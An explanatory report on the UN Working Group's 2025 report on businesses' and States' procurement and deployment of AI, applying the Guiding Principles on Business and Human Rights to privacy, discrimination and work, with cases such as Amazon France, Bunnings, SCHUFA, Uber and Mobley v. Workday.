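# Corporate Responsibility and AI Due Diligence in the UN Working Group's 2025 Report

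## The report, its authors and the principles it applies

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, is a report to the UN Human Rights Council on what governments and businesses should do when they buy and use artificial intelligence (AI) that somebody else built. The report (A/HRC/59/53) is dated 14 May 2025, and Lyra Jakulevičienė, then chair of the Working Group, presented it to the Council on 19 June 2025. It applies the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of standards from 2011, to AI. It focuses on users of AI, such as employers that rank job applicants with purchased software or insurers that price policies with it, rather than the companies that trained the models. Jakulevičienė explained this focus at a panel on 13 May 2025, where she described procurement and deployment as less explored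 than the development of AI. Her remarks are in the transcript in EuroDIG's *Perception of AI Tools in Business Operations* (2025), the record of a session at a European forum on internet governance.

### The Working Group and its method

The Working Group consists of five independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to promote the Guiding Principles. They are volunteers and speak for themselves, not for the UN. They write reports, visit countries and take up complaints against companies and States. Jakulevičienė said at EuroDIG that they take up around 100 complaints a year. They can open a dialogue with a company over a complaint but cannot issue a binding decision. A/HRC/59/53 is therefore expert advice, and the Council's debate on it did not amount to adopting its recommendations.

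The Working Group had begun work on the report by November 2024, when it held a consultation at the annual UN Forum on Business and Human Rights. In its notice for the session, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2024) said it would look at States and "non-tech businesses", and asked participants for examples of good practice, obstacles facing workers and campaigners, and effective remedies. It then called for written contributions and received more than 75 from States, businesses, academics and civil society organisations, including the Association for Progressive Communications (2025), a civil society network. The Working Group also interviewed experts, held regional consultations, and met with particular groups such as trade unions.

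This is a reasonable way to learn what worries people and what companies say they are doing, but a weaker way to learn what works. Several of the report's corporate examples come from the company's own website or from a submission by an outside body. For instance, the Working Group takes its account of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's AI principles from the company's site, and its account of the checklist that the clothing retailer H&M Group uses for AI projects from a research centre's submission. The method section mentions no audits or site visits. Such examples are evidence that a practice exists on paper, but they don't show that it protects anyone.

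### Pichamon Yeophantong's part

Pichamon Yeophantong, one of the five members, is a political scientist. Her Deakin University staff profile, *Associate Professor Pichamon Yeophantong*, describes field research on Chinese foreign policy and on the social and ecological effects of Chinese investment in developing countries. The Human Rights Council appointed her in 2022, and she is the member from the Asia-Pacific States. She was vice-chair while the Working Group was preparing the AI report. Scoop's *The New US Administration Must Recommit To Human Rights At Home* (2025), a statement by UN experts of 27 February, lists her as vice-chair and Jakulevičienė as chair. By October 2025, Yeophantong was chair.

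Jakulevičienė, a professor of law in Lithuania, appears to have led the work on AI. She was the only listed speaker at the November 2024 consultation, and her biography for the EuroDIG panel put her "in charge of preparation" of the report. The quotations in the UN's press release on ReliefWeb, *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, come either from her or from the experts jointly. No comparable record appears to name Yeophantong as lead or to quote her own views on AI, and her profile cites two other UN reports as examples of her work. As a member and vice-chair of the Working Group, she shares responsibility for the report's wording and judgements with its four other members, Jakulevičienė, Fernanda Hopenhaym, Robert McCorquodale and Damilola Olawuyi.

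### The Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) have three parts, usually called pillars. A Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General developed them, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011.

Under the first pillar, States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by others, including businesses. A State is not automatically responsible for everything a private company does, but it may breach international law if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. The second pillar is the responsibility of businesses to respect human rights. The third is access to remedy, which means that people harmed by a business should be able to obtain redress in court or through another route, such as a grievance mechanism (a complaints procedure). The Working Group's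 AI report follows the same order.

AI makes the third pillar, access to remedy, especially hard to fulfil because people often cannot tell when AI is being used. At EuroDIG, Jakulevičienė gave the example of a worker who does not know that an employer used AI and so has no way of knowing there is anything to complain about. The Working Group therefore treats disclosure as a condition of remedy.

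The second pillar matters most for businesses that use AI, and Principles 11 to 15 lay its foundations. Principle 11 sets the basic rule that a business should avoid infringing the rights of others and should deal with the adverse impacts it is involved in. An adverse impact is harm that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. The rule applies wherever the business operates, even where governments neglect their own duties, and it goes beyond compliance with local law. Good works do not make up for a failure to respect rights, so a company that funds digital training for schoolchildren still has to deal with discrimination in its hiring software.

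Under Principle 12, a company's responsibility covers at least the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights and the fundamental labour rights recognised by the International Labour Organization. The International Bill comprises the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two main covenants that turned it into treaty law. A company may pay closest attention to the rights most at risk in its industry, but it should review the whole list from time to time. The Working Group holds that technological products and services can harm virtually all internationally recognised rights, so the range relevant to AI is wide.

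Principle 13 extends the responsibility beyond a company's own conduct to harm directly linked to its products, services or operations through its business relationships, with expectations that vary by the company's degree of involvement. A business that buys an AI system from a supplier therefore has this responsibility too.

Principle 14 extends the responsibility to every business, whatever its size, sector, ownership or structure, though the means of meeting it vary. A small firm may have fewer staff and more informal procedures than a multinational, so its policies can be simpler. The United Nations text adds that some small firms can have severe impacts, which call for matching measures regardless of the firm's size. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

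The qualification matters more with AI than it did for most businesses in 2011. A recruitment agency with ten employees can now screen many thousands of applicants with rented software, so its headcount is a poor guide to how many people it can harm. Such a firm is also poorly placed to notice the harm. The Working Group observes that small and medium-sized enterprises often adopt AI to save money, without safeguards or staff who understand how the technology works. It sensibly asks larger companies to support the small ones in their value chains, but does not say what a small firm should do without that help.

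Finally, Principle 15 lists what a business needs to have in place: a public policy commitment, a human rights due diligence process for finding and dealing with its adverse impacts, and a way of remedying harm that it causes or contributes to. The purpose, according to the commentary, is for a company to "know and show" that it respects human rights.

### An expected standard, not binding law

The Guiding Principles do not by themselves create legal obligations for businesses. They are not to be read as "creating new international law obligations", and they leave legal liability and enforcement largely to national law. The first pillar restates duties that States already had under international law, so under Principle 1 States "must" protect people against abuse. The second pillar describes conduct that society expects of companies, so under Principle 11 businesses "should" respect human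 rights.

The distinction is easy to miss in the AI report because its language is sometimes firmer. For example, the Working Group writes that businesses "must" establish or take part in effective grievance mechanisms, but the sentence opens with the condition that they want to be in line with the Guiding Principles. The "must" is therefore a requirement of the standard rather than a legal duty, and a company that ignored it would not break the law for that reason alone.

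A company that falls short of the standard in the Guiding Principles might well break a law. Privacy, equality and labour laws apply to businesses that use AI, and some newer laws make parts of the standard legally binding. The Working Group gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which requires some businesses that use AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Due diligence can also help a company answer a legal claim by showing that it took reasonable steps, although, according to the commentary to the Guiding Principles, companies should not assume that it will free them from liability.

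Some governments consider the present arrangement too weak. GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025), an unofficial summary by a Geneva human rights organisation, reports that Bolivia favoured binding initiatives on AI, with voluntary guidelines as a complement, in the debate on 19 June. Colombia said it was taking part in talks on a legally binding instrument for business and human rights in general. The existing Guiding Principles cover every company in every country, but no court enforces them as such.

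### What counts as AI, and which businesses the report covers

The Working Group borrows its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The definition covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. Software that ranks job candidates easily fits the definition, because it takes applications as input and produces a ranking that influences who gets an interview.

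In the report, procurement means acquiring or obtaining an AI system. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement whose work the Working Group cites, points out in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* (2025) that the term covers private buyers too, although in ordinary policy language it often suggests government purchasing. Deployment means making the system operational and available for use in the real world. A company may buy a system and never deploy it, or it may deploy an AI function that a supplier has added to software the company bought years ago.

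The report covers States and businesses that do not design and develop AI themselves. The Working Group notes that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life, but it leaves the development stage to other UN work. The UN human rights office presented a separate report at the same Council session. *United Nations*, a news item from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, describes that report as being about technology companies, including those that design and develop AI. Jakulevičienė told the Council that the Working Group report's limited scope also excluded the use of AI in conflict, which she called an important topic for the future.

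In practice, developing AI and using it can overlap. A bank that retrains a purchased model on its own customers' records is doing some of both, and the Working Group does not say at what point such a business becomes a developer. The safer reading is that the bank has a user's responsibilities for the whole system and a developer's responsibilities for whatever it changed.

The other limit is that the Working Group concentrates on "narrow AI", meaning systems built and trained for specific tasks or for use within a set domain, such as credit-scoring models. General-purpose chatbots, which can both draft letters and summarise job applications, are hard to fit into this category, and many workplaces were using such tools by 2025. At the same EuroDIG session, Katarzyna Ellis of the consultancy EY presented a global survey of 15,000 employees in which about 75% reported using generative AI (AI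 that produces text, images or other content) for work, up from 35% a year earlier.

The limit matters less than it might, because a company's responsibility under the Guiding Principles does not depend on the type of technology it uses. But it does affect how widely the advice applies. Assessing a system's effects on people is easier when the system has one purpose, and a business whose staff use the same tool for many purposes will find less guidance in the report on where to begin.

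### How far businesses have got

The Working Group says in the report's introduction that many businesses' understanding of what their AI means for human rights "remains in its early stages". It also learned from consultations with business representatives that many companies were only beginning to identify the effects of the AI they buy and use. Some companies had adopted policies on responsible AI or added AI to their human rights strategies, but the Working Group judged these efforts limited across the private sector.

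The conclusions identify a more basic problem, which is low awareness among States and businesses of their own use of AI. Jakulevičienė had described this at EuroDIG, saying that companies sometimes told the experts they did not know which AI tools their employees were using. Employees can open a chatbot in a browser at work, and management may never find out. The Working Group says a lack of common standards and definitions makes the problem worse, even though it counts more than 1,000 AI-related standards worldwide. A company looking for instructions has trouble telling which of these apply, and they may not agree on what AI is.

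The Working Group does not say how many businesses it consulted or what share were at this early stage, so its finding that many were is an informed impression rather than a measurement. The finding may overstate how far along businesses are in general, because companies that take part in a UN consultation on human rights have probably thought about the subject more than most. The first task for a company that does not know where it uses AI is to make an inventory, since it cannot assess the effects of systems it does not know about.

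## The rights at risk: privacy, non-discrimination and work

Once a company has an inventory of its AI systems, it can ask whom each one affects. The Working Group lists business uses including customer support, stock control, credit scoring, targeted advertising and staff management. It names many rights that these uses can harm, including freedom of thought and, because some AI systems use a lot of energy and water, the right to a healthy environment. For AI in the workplace, it singles out privacy, non-discrimination and fair working conditions. Most of its concerns about customers also involve privacy and non-discrimination.

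### Privacy

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. A business may collect information about people, but it needs a good reason and should take no more than that reason requires. AI makes this rule harder to uphold because it gives companies a use for data they would once have thrown away. A profiling system links a shop's sales records to individual customers and infers things they never disclosed, such as a pregnancy or a drop in income. Employers can similarly use software to turn records of movement, attendance and output into a continuous assessment of each worker.

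The Working Group's workplace example is the €32 million fine that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, imposed in December 2023 on Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), each worker carried a scanner, and every scan fed indicators of the worker's quality, productivity and inactivity. One indicator recorded an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. Another flagged gaps of ten minutes or more, and a third flagged those between one and ten minutes. The company kept all of this data for 31 days. The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify every pause, and that the system kept several thousand people under continuous pressure.

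Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025, seven months after the date of the Working Group's report, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. The court found all three indicators lawful, according to PPC Land's trade-press article *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. It held that the 1.25-second indicator was meant to catch handling errors and did not force anyone to work at a given speed, and that the ten-minute threshold excluded shorter pauses. But it agreed with the regulator about the 31-day retention period, because Amazon could not show why it needed to keep each indicator for so long.

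The case is therefore a weaker precedent against monitoring than it was when the Working Group cited it. Close monitoring can be lawful in France if the employer can tie each measure to a purpose and separately justify how long it keeps the results. The case is also of limited relevance to AI, because the CNIL does not call the system AI in its account, and timing the gap between two scans does not require AI.

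The Australian hardware retailer Bunnings used AI to compare the faces of people entering its stores with a database of individuals it considered high-risk, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology*. The system ran in 62 stores at various times between 2018 and 2021. In November 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had broken privacy law. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists the main findings: customers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, staff lacked training, the company had no clear policy, and scanning thousands of faces was out of proportion to the problem.

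On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the Commissioner's central finding against Bunnings. It held that Bunnings could collect facial images without consent because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft, according to *Facial recognition technology on trial*, a summary by the law firm Gadens. The Tribunal upheld the findings on notice and policies, and said Bunnings should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, as the OAIC, the Commissioner's office, reported that day. The Commissioner did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she described the ruling as a case study for retailers, not a green light, and added that the law's safeguards apply even when a system keeps a facial image for only milliseconds.

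### The problem with consent

The Working Group recommends that businesses obtain "prior informed consent" for all data storage and usage (paragraph 66(f)) and request consent before they deploy AI systems (paragraph 66(j)). Read literally, these recommendations would require an employer to ask employees' permission before storing the bank details it needs to pay their wages. They would also have required Bunnings to get consent from a man who had threatened its staff before using facial recognition to identify him if he returned.

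Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Others include carrying out a contract, meeting a legal obligation and pursuing a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not outweigh. Legitimate interest was the ground in dispute at Amazon. Consent would not have made the company's 31-day storage lawful either, because the duty to keep no more data than necessary applies whichever ground a business relies on.

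The GDPR counts consent only if a person gives it freely, and its preamble says that consent is not free when someone cannot refuse without detriment. Few warehouse workers could turn down a scanner and keep their shifts, and a job applicant who objects to screening software will probably lose the chance of an interview. A signed consent form therefore gives them almost no protection, and it may do harm if the employer treats it as proof that the monitoring was justified.

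Consent makes more sense where people can refuse without losing much. In October 2026 the CNIL fined two companies in the French retail group Fnac Darty a total of €7 million, according to Journal du Net's *La CNIL inflige 7 millions d'euros d'amendes à Fnac Darty* (2026). According to the CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, their mobile app contained a tracker that users had not agreed to. It collected their browsing history to recommend products and to train the recommendation algorithm. A shopper can refuse such tracking and still buy a television, so asking first is a real safeguard.

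The wording leaves some room for a narrower reading, since the Working Group also tells businesses in 66(f) to follow data protection principles. The Working Group would have done better to say plainly that consent suits some uses and not others. Where it does not, especially at work, it is more useful to ask whether the business needs the data, whether a less intrusive method would be enough, and whether the business has told people what it is doing.

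### Non-discrimination

The right to non-discrimination protects people from being treated worse because of characteristics such as race, sex, religion or disability. It covers both deliberate exclusion and the problem AI mostly raises, which is rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group without good justification.

A hiring model trained on ten years of a company's recruitment decisions learns which applications resemble those of people the company hired. If managers preferred men in those years, applications with features common among male applicants will score well. Removing the applicant's sex from the data does not remove this bias, because other details, such as a career break or a sports club, partly reveal it. The buyer sees only a ranking and may assume it is objective.

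The Working Group describes the same weakness in credit and insurance, where historical data may reflect past discrimination or include too few examples from some groups. Lenders also have little data to correct a model's errors about groups they used to turn away, because they learn whether people repay only by lending to them. In retail, software that uses customers' data to set prices may charge some groups more, even if nobody intended it, because location or browsing habits stand in for race or age.

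For finance and insurance, the Working Group suggests data ethics principles, an ethics committee, working groups across departments and systems that customers can understand. These could help, but a lender would still have to compare outcomes to find out whether its model refuses one group more often than another. The Working Group does call for bias testing, but in the next paragraph, which is mainly about AI that screens business partners.

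People also need explanations, because someone who cannot learn how a company reached a decision can hardly show that it was discriminatory. The leading European case, which the Working Group cites in a footnote, concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of the calculation but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision about her, not SCHUFA.

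The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions, some of which carry a right to human review and to contest the result. Without the ruling, the agency could have said that the lender made the decision, while the lender would not have known how the score was calculated. The ruling makes discrimination easier to discover, though the Court did not find that SCHUFA's scores discriminated against anyone.

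### New York City's bias audits

A more direct safeguard is to measure bias and publish the result. The Working Group points to New York City's bias audit law, Local Law 144, as a practice that could extend to AI in general. The law took effect in 2023. It bars employers from using an automated tool for employment decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

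The main measure is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum. *Null Compliance* (2024) also points out that the audits cover only race and gender. They leave out disability, which the Working Group specifically mentions in its discussion of AI at work.

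Few audits have been published. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* reports 19 in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the audit reports they could find up to early November 2024, 44 in total, covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. This is not a compliance rate, because some of those companies may not use such tools for jobs in the city.

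Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, which also makes it hard to tell who is breaking it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or able to override other conclusions, including a human's. An employer who says that recruiters merely consult the ranking can conclude that it does not need an audit. The SCHUFA test instead depends on how heavily the decision-maker relies on the score, though the lender in that case could also have claimed that it merely consulted the score.

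Official enforcement has not filled the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The sample is too small to give a citywide rate, and a potential breach is not a proven one, but the difference suggests that the department's checks were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, and applicants often did not know that software had screened them, according to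 the Comptroller's summary as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The Working Group praised the law's requirements but did not examine how it was working. A city or country that copies it would need a definition that employers cannot easily avoid and inspectors who look for undeclared tools.

### Work

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognizes everyone's right to just and favourable conditions of work, including fair pay, safe conditions, rest and an equal chance of promotion. People also have the right to form trade unions and, under the International Labour Organization's fundamental standards, to bargain collectively.

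AI affects these rights most when it takes over part of a manager's job, an arrangement often called algorithmic management. A delivery company's software might predict demand, offer tasks to particular workers, time how long they take and use the results to decide who gets the next offer. Each step can be reasonable on its own, but together they mean that workers are constantly assessed, often without knowing what the software rewards. The Working Group describes constant pressure to meet targets, a considerable loss of autonomy and difficulty in challenging opaque processes. It relies partly on a submission from Fairwork, a research project on platform work, and gives no figures for how many workers are affected.

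Unions also find it much harder to bargain over rules that are built into a supplier's software, and that the local manager cannot explain, than over a written rota. The Working Group notes that the workers most affected are frequently those on zero-hour or short-term contracts or hired through intermediaries, who often cannot exercise their bargaining rights anyway. A bad score can end their offers of work without a dismissal that they could contest. Some unions have won a right to information, as in Just Eat's 2021 agreement in Spain.

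In the largest recent case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 for decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers lost their income through Uber while locked out. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls the fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law. Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed, so the decision is not final.

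The regulator relied on Article 22, the same rule as in SCHUFA, and on Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. Its deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed those decisions first, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The rule applies equally to a small courier firm with rented software, although Uber is a platform company and not a typical buyer of AI. This protection can also be slow, as the fine came four years after the period under investigation ended.

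The Working Group favours human involvement too, and cites the staffing company Adecco, which aims in its principles to keep a person involved in decisions such as recruitment and dismissal. A reviewer with two minutes per case and no authority to disagree will mostly confirm what the software proposes, which gives workers little protection. The Working Group accepts that some automated decisions are undesirable even with human oversight, but does not say which workplace decisions it has in mind.

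The Working Group also sees benefits. Participants in its consultations mentioned systems that monitor air quality or workers' fatigue in dangerous industries such as mining, and the Working Group thinks AI could help correct pay gaps, biased promotion patterns and badly distributed workloads. Fatigue monitoring is riskier than air monitoring because it collects data about individual workers, which an employer could also use to decide whose contract to renew. Its benefit is easier to defend if the employer rules out such uses in advance. The Working Group gives no example of a company that has used AI to make pay or promotion fairer.

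Some of the workers at risk have no contact with the company that uses the AI. Data workers label images, rate answers and remove violent or sexual material so that developers can train their models, often for outsourcing firms in poorer countries. In 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of abuse for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, took home less than $2 an hour. The Working Group says that the exploitation of workers in AI value chains remains "largely underexplored", but its own report gives the subject little attention. The remark comes in a paragraph on government purchasing, again with a reference to Fairwork. In the part on businesses, the nearest equivalent is advice to examine training datasets, "including labelling methods and conditions". A company buying AI could start by asking its supplier who labelled the data, where they worked and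 what they earned.

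## Who answers for harm: developers and deployers

Under Principle 13, a business may cause harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. John Ruggie, the Special Representative who developed the Guiding Principles, explained in a letter to the head of the International Labour Organization that each situation carries a different responsibility (Ruggie, 2016). For example, a retailer whose own software turns disabled people away is in a different position from one whose software supplier underpaid its data workers. The table shows how this distinction and the responses set out in Principles 19 and 22 apply to a retailer's hiring.

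| Involvement | Example | What the retailer should do | Does it owe remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Its managers refuse to interview disabled applicants | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contributes to it | It pays a recruitment agency purely by speed, so the agency skips adjustments for disabled applicants | Stop its contribution and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm | Yes, alone or with others |
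| Is directly linked to it | The contractor that cleans its stores hires cleaners with biased software | Use its leverage, try to increase it and, if that fails, consider ending the contract | No, though it may help |

The line between contributing to harm and being linked to it matters most, because only companies that cause or contribute to harm are responsible for providing remedy. The line is also hard to draw. The United Nations commentary counts omissions among a company's activities, so a company can contribute to harm by failing to act, but the commentary does not specify how serious the failure has to be. A company facing a claim also has an incentive to describe itself as merely linked.

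### A hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants

Suppose a retailer buys a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs. The tool gives low scores to people with long gaps in employment, and the retailer automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. Some of the rejected applicants were out of work because of a disability and could do the job well. Neither the tool's developer nor the retailer intended this or checked for it.

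The retailer chose the tool, set the cut-off and turned the applicants away, so it caused the harm or at least contributed to it. It might argue that it is only linked to the harm, since the vendor built the tool, but that would be hard to sustain. The vendor contributed by selling a hiring tool without checking which applicants it marks down. The retailer should stop the automatic rejections, and both companies should help put things right for the people affected.

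The retailer bears more responsibility if it ignored a warning. If a disability organisation wrote to the retailer in March about employment gaps, and the retailer kept using the tool until September, it can no longer describe the later rejections as unforeseen. The vendor still answers for the design unless it sent the warning itself, along with a corrected version that the retailer never installed. Most of the responsibility for the later rejections then moves to the retailer.

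Changing a tool's settings can also shift responsibility. If the tool ignored employment gaps until the retailer switched on a filter for them, the retailer is the main cause of the harm. The vendor's part depends on what it knew and said about the filter. It contributed to the harm if it advertised the filter as a quick way to shorten the list, but may be only linked to the harm if it warned customers not to use the filter to reject people.

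Now suppose the vendor had tested the tool, found that disabled applicants passed at a much lower rate, and did not tell the retailer. The vendor bears most of the blame. The retailer still has to help remedy the harm, because the United Nations commentary on Principle 22 covers harm that a company did not foresee or could not prevent. The retailer may have a good claim against the vendor for the cost, though a weaker one if it never asked for test results.

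The Guiding Principles contain no formula for dividing that cost, so contracts and national courts have to settle it. The applicants should not have to wait while the companies dispute their shares.

### How companies pass responsibility along

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights argues that AI's global and complex value chains make it unclear who should answer for harm, and that the expertise a company needs to deal with the problem is often spread across several of its teams (paragraph 39). Accountability can also end up with small firms further down the value chain (paragraph 40).

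The Working Group says that a business's responsibility extends to AI systems that other companies developed (paragraph 5), though this does not make the buyer answerable for everything the developer did. The Working Group also says that businesses "cannot outsource their responsibilities to respect human rights" (paragraph 53), but that sentence supports the general point less firmly because it concerns companies that use AI to screen their business partners and carry out human rights due diligence.

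The Working Group gives the Spanish football league as an example of a business trying to avoid responsibility. The league was fined for allegedly failing to assess the data protection risks of biometric identification systems before they were introduced in stadiums. It contested the fine, claiming that it was not responsible for processing the biometric data. The Working Group does not discuss the regulator's reasoning or any later ruling, so its account does not establish that the league's argument was wrong.

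The league's defence also addresses a narrower question than the Guiding Principles do. European data protection law places the main responsibility on whoever decides why and how to process the data. A league could successfully argue that it did not make those decisions and still have contributed to the harm, for instance by requiring clubs to install the scanners. If the clubs had installed them on their own initiative, the league might only be linked to the harm, and should then use its influence over the clubs.

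### Mobley v. Workday

In the Spanish case, a user of technology denied responsibility, while *Mobley v. Workday* is about whether a vendor can leave responsibility to its users. Workday sells software that employers in the United States use to screen applicants. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and was rejected for all of them, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

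Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but found it plausible that Workday was an employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and did more than apply the employers' criteria. In July 2024 the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue those about the software's unequal effects.

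In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, which other applicants can join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The court also ordered the company to produce its customer list, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. The law firm sees a risk of joint liability and of further claims against employers, so a ruling against Workday would not necessarily protect its customers.

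In June 2026 the court let disability claims proceed as well. According to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, Mobley alleges that the software may rely on signs such as employment gaps, which can correlate with disability or illness. This is the same mechanism as in the retailer example. Duane Morris, another law firm, points out that the court was deciding Workday's motion to dismiss and did not make a final ruling on the merits. The decision did not establish that Workday's tools discriminate.

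Workday has also challenged the legal basis for the age claims. It argues that they depend on a federal agency's reading of the law, which courts no longer have to defer to after a 2024 Supreme Court ruling. According to Chang, the district court responded that its holding did not depend on deference.

One difficulty with the agency theory is that an agent normally acts under the control of whoever appoints it, and employers cannot see how the software works. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if employers seldom use it. Employers can end the contract, reconfigure or switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. This is a reasonable argument for holding vendors liable, but it also weakens the employers' excuses, because they could have used these powers to prevent the harm. Chang would not hold vendors liable if they only supply a tool, such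 as a database that does not score anyone.

### Leverage over developers

A buyer usually has the most leverage before it signs the contract. The Working Group recommends that businesses use tenders to require respect for international human rights standards, thorough due diligence and open reporting of possible harm (paragraph 66(h)). It also suggests requiring a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components) or documents that help explain how a system works (paragraph 46). Buyers can also encourage or require suppliers to cooperate in remedying harm.

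The retailer in the example would do better to ask for the pass rates of disabled applicants, the right to run its own tests, and notice of any update that could change the scores. A list of components would be of little use because it does not show whom the tool rejects.

Vendors may reply that such information is confidential. The Working Group wants algorithmic transparency to take precedence over trade secrets and intellectual property, especially where the risk to human rights is high, but does not say who should see what. Other rules give confidentiality more weight. Principle 21 protects "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality" when a company communicates about its human rights impacts. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarizes the EU AI Act's value chain rules as requiring respect for trade secrets in line with existing law.

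A vendor can avoid much of the conflict by showing its test results to buyers and auditors under a confidentiality agreement while keeping its source code secret. That would not help a rejected applicant who wants an explanation, like the woman who asked SCHUFA about her credit score. The Working Group is right that when a decision seriously affects someone, secrecy should give way at least far enough for that person to understand and contest the result.

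Most buyers cannot negotiate any of this. A business with three shops, for example, has to accept the supplier's standard contract or go without. In its discussion of government purchasing, the Working Group observes that only a few large businesses design and develop AI, which limits choice and can lock buyers in, although open-source systems have widened the options somewhat. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants at a Geneva meeting in July 2026 described a similar imbalance between AI start-ups and the large companies that supply their models, computing power and data, and encouraged those companies to share expertise and testing resources.

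The Working Group proposes that buyers act together, since many use the same developers. It cites the Responsible Business Alliance, whose more than 250 members can share guidance on AI ethics, and a business council that UNESCO runs with companies that develop or use AI. It gives no example of buyers who persuaded a developer to change a product.

Ruggie's more concrete example of collective leverage was the Bangladesh Accord, an agreement on safety in clothing factories. But in that case large brands were buying from many smaller factories, whereas in AI many small buyers often face a few large developers, who can more easily ignore them. Joint pressure looks more promising for hiring tools, where vendors compete for employers' business, than for the large models those tools are built on.

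A business that cannot gain enough leverage should consider ending the relationship, after weighing any harm this would do. If the supplier is crucial and has no reasonable substitute, the business may stay for a time, but under the United Nations commentary it should show continuing efforts to reduce the harm and accept the consequences of staying. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the business needs to see a change.

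Small firms have more options than this suggests, because a firm needs leverage only to change what other companies do. The owner of three shops does not need the vendor's agreement to switch off automatic rejection, read the low-scoring applications or stop using the tool for hiring. If the firm itself is causing the harm, it should take these steps however powerful the vendor is.

### General-purpose models and agents

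The hiring example involves two companies, but a product built on a general-purpose model often involves at least three. A developer trains the model, a software firm turns it into a recruitment assistant, and the retailer connects the assistant to its own records and writes instructions for it. If the assistant is an agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, it may find candidates, message them and reject some without anyone approving each step.

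*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single organisation controls such a chain from end to end, and argues that placing the whole regulatory burden on one party would make that party liable for things outside its knowledge and control. The Guiding Principles avoid this problem because they base each company's responsibility on what it did, whatever it calls itself. The division of responsibility between developers and deployers therefore holds in principle for models and agents that deployers adapt.

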